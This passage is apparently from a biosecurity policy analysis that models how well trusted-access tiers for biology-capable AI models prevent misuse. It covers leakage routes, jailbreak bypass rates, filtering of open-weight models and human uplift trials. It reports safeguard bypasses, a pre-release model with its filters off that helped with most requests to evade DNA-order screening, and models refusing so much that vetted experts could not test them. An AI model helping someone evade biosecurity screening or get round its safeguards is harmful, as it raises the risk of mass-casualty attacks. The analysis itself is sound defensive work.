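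### How the restricted help leaks out

Would-be misusers can get the restricted help by getting past the safeguards on a public version of the model, by passing the vetting and misusing their own account, or by using somebody else's account. If these routes succeed independently with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, then:

**Leakage = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)**

With invented values of 15%, 10% and 10%, leakage is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 31%. Three fairly modest weaknesses are therefore enough to produce roughly the 30% in the earlier worked example. Halving the 15% would reduce leakage to about 25%, and halving either 10% would reduce it to about 27%.

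The routes probably aren't independent. A group skilled enough to steal an account may also be better at getting past filters. Total leakage would then be lower than the formula gives, because the same people would succeed by every route, but the people who got through would be the more capable ones.

The safeguards on closed models are imperfect. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards for many different requests, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other closed models have held up better, though against simpler attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of the Claude models tested. The researchers work for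 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their tests covered cyber misuse. A closed model's developer can reduce such failures after release by repairing weaknesses.

Vetting can establish that an applicant works at a real laboratory, but not what the applicant intends. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing, impersonation and the difficulty of verifying intent among the main obstacles to tiered access in biology. They add that institutions differ in how well they can oversee their staff, and OpenAI's tiers depend heavily on that oversight.

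The more accounts a tier has, the more likely it is that an outsider will get into one. Suppose a tier has 1,000 accounts and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over by an outsider in a given year. The chance that at least one is taken over that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10,000 accounts, it is practically certain. But leakage includes only the would-be misusers who get in, and most account thieves probably want something else, such as money. A stolen account is therefore evidence that outsiders can get in this way, but not of how much account theft adds to leakage.

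A developer may disable the filters around a model so that approved scientists can work without interruptions. The refusals trained into the model then have to stop the most dangerous requests. SecureBio found in October that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests.

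SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100% of the requests with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed the problem. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, less than three weeks after SecureBio delivered its first findings.

Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that approved customers ever had the faulty version. But SecureBio warns that developers might disable filters for trusted access, and GPT-Rosalind's June version already ran without real-time blocking. Without that blocking, trained refusals are the main safeguard that can stop a malicious request before the user has the answer. Anyone assessing a tier should therefore ask for refusal rates on the exact configuration that approved users get, both initially and after each update.

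### What monitoring still catches

The earlier formula left out the benefit of catching people who misuse the closed service, which a developer can still do after an open model has matched the restricted one. The size of this benefit depends on how many misusers start with the closed service, perhaps because they already know the product, and how many of them the developer stops:

**Successes averted by monitoring = attempts × share who use the service × share of those stopped × chance of success otherwise**

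Suppose there are two attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success using either model. If 40% of attempts begin on the closed service and the developer stops a quarter of those, monitoring averts 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01 successes a year. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 0.014 that the tier itself averted in the earlier example, where the open model was slightly worse.

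This benefit doesn't come entirely from vetting. A developer could also watch for misuse on a closed model available to every customer, and might see more misusers that way. Refusals can make detection harder, because a person who is refused may switch to an open model, where the developer can't see them. The developer keeps more of the benefit if it records and investigates the attempts it refuses.

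Vetting makes alarms easier to resolve. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, one of whom is planning harm, and its monitors flag 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else. They will flag about 100 innocent people, so a flagged user has less than a 1% chance of being the one planning harm. If users are anonymous, the developer has little information to tell them apart. In a trusted-access tier, the developer knows who they are and where they work, and can ask their institution whether the work is authorised.

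Anthropic's decision in September to block scientists whose work could support biological weapons shows that developers act on what they detect. But a single case can't show what share of misusers they catch, and careful misusers have an obvious reason to avoid a monitored service. Monitoring is probably most useful against impulsive or poorly informed people, and it adds little against a well-organised group that uses a private model to stay hidden.

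### Can an open model keep a safeguard?

A tier would be more useful if the open alternatives had safeguards that users couldn't remove. Refusal training isn't such a safeguard, because it changes a model's responses without removing the underlying knowledge. A short delay for safety work may not produce one either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, but Fasano and colleagues published their high bypass rates for the same model in late September.

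Another approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that The Counterfactual summarises, tested this by removing text related to biological risk and comparing the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter language models with an unfiltered one. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on tests of hazardous biological knowledge and kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

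The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological risk. That much text is roughly equal to tens of thousands of scientific papers, which would take a person some effort to collect.

Computing power was much less of an obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this further training took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One modern data-centre chip can do that in less than a day. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that filtering can withstand a cheap attempt to undo it, but doesn't show how well it would work against a group with more text and a larger budget.

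A more basic weakness of filtering is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Adding another defence inside the model helped, but no defence in the study withstood further training and supplied documents together. This limit matters because current models routinely search the web and read long documents. Filtering might still hold back beginners, who don't know what to look for.

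Later work on biological design models is less encouraging, because Maiwald and colleagues easily undid the filtering of their protein models. The two results don't directly conflict, because a protein model can learn from a ready-made public collection of sequences, while a language model has to relearn a wide range of facts from text. But filtering may not last equally well in every kind of model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also less than a hundredth of GLM-5.2's size, and larger models may be better at using supplied documents to fill gaps in what they know.

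The Counterfactual also describes alignment pretraining, in which developers add more text about well-behaved AI to the training data. In one study, this cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect lasted through the usual later stages of training. But that study concerned how a model behaves by itself, so it gives little reason to expect the model to resist deliberate retraining for misuse.

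*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) argues that technical safeguards could make open models safer when combined with new standards and better-prepared societies. Few developers yet provide the evidence such standards would need. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation methods for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the proposals, and most met none.

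Even durable filtering might do little to protect an access tier. If an open developer filtered out only the top band, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, its model would be safer but would still be trained on the middle band, which a tier reserves for approved users. To protect the tier, open developers would also have to filter out general virus engineering and similar methods, and every scientist who relies on open models would lose that help.

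## How much the withheld help raises the chance of success

An open-weight model may answer every question that a tier restricts, but less well than the restricted model. How much this matters depends on how many more people would succeed with the better answers. The protection formula expresses this as the chance of success with the restricted model minus the chance with the best open alternative.

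Almost all uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. These trials give a rough upper limit on how much extra help a trusted-access tier withholds from people who have an open-weight model. Those people also have the internet, so a restricted model should help them no more than it helps people who have only the internet.

### Novices in a laboratory

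*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 people, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

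The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Each p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
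| Grew cells successfully, participants who completed the trial | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but the estimate is very imprecise because only nine people finished all three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the success rate with AI could be between about 1.6% and 17%. The earlier worked example assumed a difference of one percentage point between the restricted and open models, and the trial's results are consistent with a benefit from AI ten times that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

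The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

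The models did worst on DNA assembly, often suggesting the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that a text-only open model such as GLM-5.2 would be only slightly less helpful for that task than a model that accepts images.

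Participants in the trial had access to OpenAI o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, plus GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had overtaken both o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The trial's results are therefore probably a better guide to the help an unvetted person can now get from a downloaded model than to the help the restricted models of late 2026 can give. Access tiers can no longer withhold much of whatever benefit the mid-2025 models gave novices.

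In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

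After they learned the result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, an increase of about one percentage point a year. At that rate, the share of novices who finish would differ by only a third to two thirds of a percentage point between two models four to eight months apart. But the same forecasters had just been badly wrong, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

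### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when they worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology benchmark, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

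In this study, AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

The two studies probably differ because novices at a computer could hand in the model's answer, while participants in the laboratory had to carry out the model's advice themselves and notice when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, since both studies relied on o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

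Success in the laboratory also required completing several tasks in a row. AI made participants about 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells. If AI had no effect on the other two core tasks, it would raise the share of participants who finished all three from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly be too small to detect that difference. AI could therefore give large gains on written questions and a small, undetected gain in the laboratory.

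One of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design task, showed no benefit from AI. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Every participant received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding the right information. The evidence is limited, though, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

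### Why physical work limits the benefit

Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of success with an open model, the whole project has a 35% chance (0.9^10). A restricted model that raised each step's chance to 95% would raise the project's chance to 60%, a gain of 25 percentage points.

If one of the ten steps is difficult hands-on work that succeeds 10% of the time whichever model the person uses, the overall chance of success falls to 3.9% with the open-weight model and 6.3% with the restricted one. The restricted model's advantage shrinks to 2.4 percentage points. Withholding it then prevents about a tenth as much harm as before, even though it helps just as much with the other nine steps.

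A real attempt would involve more such steps than the trial did. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone attempting misuse would have to find equipment, obtain materials without raising suspicion and keep going after failures. DNA suppliers might also screen their orders.

Automation may weaken these limits. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by a language model. They also describe another system that grew cells about as well as people do. A lone actor is unlikely to own such equipment, so automation would probably help organised groups and states first.

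Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that argues researchers overstate the importance of hands-on know-how. Its evidence is that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from commercially made DNA. Accurate guidance matters, but this evidence doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

### Novices making plans

Developers often test novices on written plans, which are quicker and safer to study than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zhang and colleagues report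 that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections.

A much larger study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights found less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had more than 500 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, 139 of them biological. Each person planning a biological attack played a lone attacker with $7,500. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which people had used AI. Uplift was smallest for biology, where it did not meet the study's definition of "material".

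Under that strict definition, a gain had to be statistically significant, equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and present both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. For a chance of success rated from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points. A restricted model could therefore add one or two points, enough to justify a tier in the earlier example, and Gupta and colleagues would still report no material uplift.

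Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed to evaluate a tier because it tests one AI model against another. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, the company asked twenty people with no science education beyond school to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3. After five hours, nine of the Beam users' plans and eight of the Kimi K3 users' plans scored zero.

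The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The difference may mainly reflect which group that person happened to join. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Both groups mostly failed, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped. Both models also have open weights, so the trial doesn't measure what a restricted model would add.

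### Trained scientists

Evidence is scarcest for people who already have laboratory skills, though a tier may matter most for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anyone using a restricted model is 1.4 times as likely to succeed as they would be with an open one. A novice with a 0.1% chance using the open model would gain 0.04 percentage points, while a skilled scientist with a 10% chance would gain 4 points, so an attempt by the scientist would contribute a hundred times as much to the protection formula.

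Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These expectations rest on reasoning, because no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained scientists in the lab. Anthropic has found that biologists with doctorates write better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but those exercises did not test lab work either.

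Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio had three PhD scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, talk to the model for about 22 hours in total. They found that the model usually gave high-level direction on risky topics and withheld practical detail. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that it might help experienced people identify the main obstacles in a project, choose a research direction and work with biological design tools. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that closely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew of.

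SecureBio had no control group and didn't compare the model with an open one, so these conversations can't measure uplift. They may also understate how much a trusted-access tier helps an expert, because the model refused so many questions in the scientists' own fields that they couldn't explore its full knowledge. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-Rosalind to answer sophisticated biology questions.

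OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine laboratory procedure over repeated rounds of experiments, and the model came up with a new mechanism. This shows that a model can contribute ideas that work when competent people run the experiments, but not how much better those people did than they would have with an open model.

### Known and novel weapons

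Developers judge their models against danger thresholds. Under Anthropic's, a model reaches CB-1 if it can provide serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can do so with novel ones. These thresholds are similar to OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

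Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards in biology and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The value of this access tier therefore depends on how far the model without those safeguards exceeds the best open-weight model, and on whether either threshold lies between them.

| Best open-weight model | Restricted model | What the tier mainly withholds |
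|---|---|---|
| Below CB-1 | Past CB-1 | Serious help with known weapons |
| Past CB-1 | Past CB-1, below CB-2 | Better or faster help with known weapons, and partial help with novel ones |
| Past CB-1, below CB-2 | Past CB-2 | Serious help with novel weapons |
| Past CB-2 | Past CB-2 | Better or faster help with both |

The second row probably describes the situation in December 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, the best of them are about as capable as closed models released between April and August. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, released in April, as High, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities. Open models have therefore probably reached or nearly reached the threshold for known weapons, and nobody has announced that a restricted model has passed the threshold for novel weapons.

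Reflection AI's rating of Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons doesn't contradict this, because the company gives that rating when a model adds no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam would still be rated Limited if every other open model had already passed CB-1.

Whether the best restricted models reach CB-2 is uncertain. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A tier that restricts access to a model below CB-2 may therefore still keep valuable help from skilled groups.

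The evidence behind these judgements is also limited. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on exercises with human experts. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says the earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new wording is strictly harder to meet and wrongly treats rare expertise as the only obstacle that counts. Under the new wording, a model could fall below CB-2 and still greatly improve a skilled team's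 chances of developing a novel weapon.

### A slope or a jump?

The chance of a successful attack might rise steadily with a model's biological capability, so that every improvement adds a little danger. It might instead stay nearly flat until models can supply some missing piece, then rise sharply and flatten again.

The table compares the two curves using an invented capability scale on which the open model always trails by 10 points. On the slope, each point of capability raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. On the jump curve, the chance is 2% when capability is below 55 and 7% when it is above 55.

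| Open model's capability | Restricted model's capability | Restricted model's advantage on the slope | Restricted model's advantage on the jump curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 1 percentage point | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| 60 | 70 | 1 percentage point | 0 |

With the earlier example's two attempts a year and 30% leakage, a tier averts a constant 0.014 successes a year on the slope. On the jump curve, it averts 0.07 a year from when the restricted model makes the jump until an open model does, and none before or after.

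For novices, the evidence favours a small, gradual increase in the chance of success as AI help improves. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI moved participants slightly further through most stages, without a sudden rise in the number who finished. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also expected gradual change. They estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 if a future trial had various results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of participants finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group did and 1.3% if 50% did, which is close to a straight line. These estimates are opinions, though, and the laboratory trial tested essentially one generation of models, so it measured the effect at only one level of AI capability.

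Across a large group, the average chance of success would probably rise gradually as models get stronger, even if each person's chance jumps once a model supplies what that person lacks. People lack different things, so some would make the jump with a weaker model and others only with a stronger one.

That reasoning is weaker for skilled teams trying to create something novel. There would be few such teams, and if they all lacked the same rare expertise, their chances of success could rise sharply once a model supplied it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to catch this possibility. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help such teams even though it is below CB-2, which suggests that their chances rise gradually, or at least start rising before the threshold. But no trials have tested experts in the laboratory, so a sudden jump remains a serious possibility.

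### Why a direct comparison is missing

No published trial appears to have given one group a restricted model and another group an open one. Developers usually compare their model with the internet, because they want to know whether it adds to the danger the internet already poses. Outside researchers would need a developer's cooperation to test a restricted model with its safeguards relaxed. Such in-depth studies also often don't fit into commercial release cycles, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the laboratory trial's authors. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

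The difference may also be too small to detect. For a conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

**People per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. A trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to distinguish the 5% and 4% success rates in the worked example. That is nearly 90 times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues had.

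A smaller trial could still narrow the uncertainty if it measured progress through each stage, because differences are easier to see there than in final success. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. To inform decisions about a tier, the trial should compare the exact configuration approved users get with the best open model with its refusals removed. It should also include people with some laboratory training, because a difference too small to detect among novices could be much larger among them.

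## What a delay of a few months is worth

Within months, open-weight models will probably match any advantage a restricted model has today, so critics are largely right that an access tier only delays the spread of dangerous help. But a delay prevents some attacks while it lasts and gives defenders time to prepare. Its value depends on how fast the danger is growing and what defenders finish in the meantime.

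### Why abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why other developers catch up while the leaders stay ahead. Money buys computing power, and algorithms turn that computing power into a model's performance:

**Performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to (hardware price performance applied to investment)**

Better chips and algorithms make AI models cheaper to train over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in computation per dollar about every two years, while algorithmic improvements halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model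 that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in just over three and a half years. Costs may fall at a different rate for other kinds of model.

As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new ability first, followed by mid-sized companies and eventually individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the biggest spenders have moved on to something better.

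Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. For an access tier, the lag therefore ends as soon as one developer that can afford to train a comparable model publishes its weights. This is why the lag for language models is months, even though it would be years before an individual would-be misuser could afford to train one.

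The leaders also keep their advantage only while better performance is useful. If a task has a ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leaders stop improving when they reach it and everyone else catches up. An access tier would lose its value if further improvements in models stopped raising an attacker's chance of success. That could happen early for novices, if hands-on laboratory work is what stops them.

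### The case for using the interval

The best-known argument for treating this delay as an opportunity is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government watching the most advanced AI can concentrate on a few enormous training runs. But preventing novices from making a known pathogen means restricting a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

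The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares published model weights with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons have been expensive but somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that published weights don't have.

Toner concludes that trying to restrict such models indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. She would instead use the gap between frontier and widely available models, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society harder to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion, so its benefits don't depend on keeping the capability scarce.

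This argument is compatible with access tiers. Toner values the current practice of keeping new models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and supports limited efforts to extend that period. She objects to a policy that relies on restriction and has no plan for when the restriction ends.

She also suggests lengthening the window by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She considers the window for helping novices create known pathogens to have been open already in 2025, because OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. As of December 2026, open-weight models have probably reached or nearly reached that level. Defenders who acted on the warning would therefore have had well over a year to prepare, much longer than the four to eight months by which open models trail closed ones.

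### Putting time into the formula

The protection formula can include time if we assume how fast AI raises the chance of success. Keep the earlier example's two attempts a year and 30% leakage, and suppose that the newest restricted model raises the chance of success by three percentage points a year, another invented figure. Open-weight models follow the same path some months later. Then:

**Protection per year = attempts per year × (1 − leakage) × yearly rise in the chance of success × lag in years**

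If the open model lags by four months, a third of a year, it is always one percentage point behind. The tier then averts 2 × 0.7 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.014 successes a year, the same as in the earlier example. With a 12-month lag, it would avert 0.042 a year. This protection continues for as long as the lag lasts.

Now suppose the chance of success stays at 1% until a restricted model supplies some missing piece, then jumps to 5%. Open models supply the same piece four months later. During those four months, the tier prevents 2 × 0.7 × 0.04 × 1/3, or about 0.019 successes. After that, it prevents none until the next jump.

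| Lag | Averted per year if success rises steadily | Averted in total by delaying one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 6 months | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 8 months | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| 12 months | 0.042 | 0.056 |

The same arithmetic applies to both cases. A steady rise of three points a year takes 16 months to add four points, and 16 months at 0.014 a year also comes to about 0.019. The protection over the whole period depends on the total rise in the chance of success multiplied by the length of the delay. The shape of the curve determines only when the protection comes, and an assessor may not know whether a jump is near.

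These calculations assume a rolling restriction, in which the developer puts each new model behind the tier. A one-off delay is worth much less. Suppose the developer restricts one model and never improves on it. Open models start one percentage point behind and close the gap over four months, so the average gap is half a point. The tier averts 2 × 0.7 × 0.005 × 1/3, or about 0.002 successes, and none afterwards. A rolling restriction averts six times as many each year.

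Under a rolling restriction, people outside the tier get every ability eventually, but they are always some months behind. "Merely a delay" is therefore accurate for each ability but misleading for the tier as a whole. People outside the tier stay behind only if the developer keeps producing better models and restricting them.

The danger keeps growing even under a rolling restriction. The next table continues the steady rise from the earlier example, in which 5% of attempts succeeded with the restricted model and 4% with the open one.

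| | Now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the restricted model | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| Chance of success with the open model | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year without a tier | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| Expected successes per year with a tier | 0.086 | 0.146 | 0.206 |
| Share of successes the tier averts | 14% | 9% | 6% |

The tier prevents the same number of successes each year, but a shrinking share of the total. After one year, expected successes with the tier are well above the starting level without it. In this example, a government that relied on the tier alone would delay any given level of danger by less than three months, because leakage removes some of the benefit of the four-month lag.

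### How preparation changes the value of a delay

Toner's argument is strongest when a defence can stop the danger from growing, or even reduce it. Suppose the chance of success jumps from 1% to 5%, and defenders need 12 months from the jump to put an effective countermeasure in place. If everyone outside the tier got the new ability immediately, the jump would add 0.056 expected successes among the people a tier could have kept out. With a four-month lag, they would have the ability for only eight of the 12 months, and the figure would fall to 0.037. The lag would remove a third of the extra danger during the wait, and a 12-month lag would remove all of it.

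Early access could also help defenders put checks in place sooner. In the earlier example, checks on DNA orders or elsewhere averted 0.043 successes a year, so having them four months earlier would avert about 0.014, as many as the tier's restriction averts in a year. Helping defenders work faster may therefore be at least as valuable as keeping the model from other people.

The two benefits are separate, though. A developer could give vaccine researchers free access and still sell the same model to everyone else. An access tier adds a head start for defenders, which is valuable only if their work depends on the model and they can finish something useful before the open version appears.

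### What defenders are doing with the window

OpenAI has built this idea into its tiers. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the company wants projects on disease surveillance, epidemic modelling, medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, and non-medical measures. OpenAI also extended access to selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries.

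The early partners work on different parts of the problem. OpenAI reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are using it for DNA screening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

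OpenAI expects the advantage to be temporary. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, predicts that these capabilities will continue to spread. The company wants its partners to build strong defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". The plan says OpenAI's work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, but sets no dates for them.

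The first head start has probably almost run out. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind in April, so with a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model would match the original version sometime between August and December 2026. Defenders have since received newer versions, which keeps them ahead in capability. But much of their work takes longer than any one version's lead:

| Measure | Rough time needed | Fits in four to eight months? |
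|---|---|---|
| Test a new model and warn governments and DNA suppliers | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Improve existing DNA-screening software | Months | Probably |
| Stockpile protective equipment | Months to years | Partly |
| Require all DNA suppliers to screen orders | Years | No |
| Develop a universal flu vaccine or broad antiviral drugs | Many years | No |

The timings are rough judgements, but the history of DNA screening supports the one for legislation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included screening rules. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, dates the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory to the spring of 2026. Getting from the order to the bill took about two and a half years, or five consecutive six-month lags.

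The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) also has access to GPT-Rosalind. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to make it possible to develop a vaccine against a new epidemic in that time. The hundred days can't be compared directly with a four-month lag, because they begin once scientists know which pathogen they face, which in a deliberate attack would be after the release. Defenders can use the adaptation window to build the factories, trial networks and vaccine designs that make such speed possible, but this work takes years. COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took about 11 months to reach their first authorisation.

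OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. This limits defenders as well as attackers. A better model might find a promising antiviral in an afternoon, but patients can't take it until someone has tested and manufactured it.

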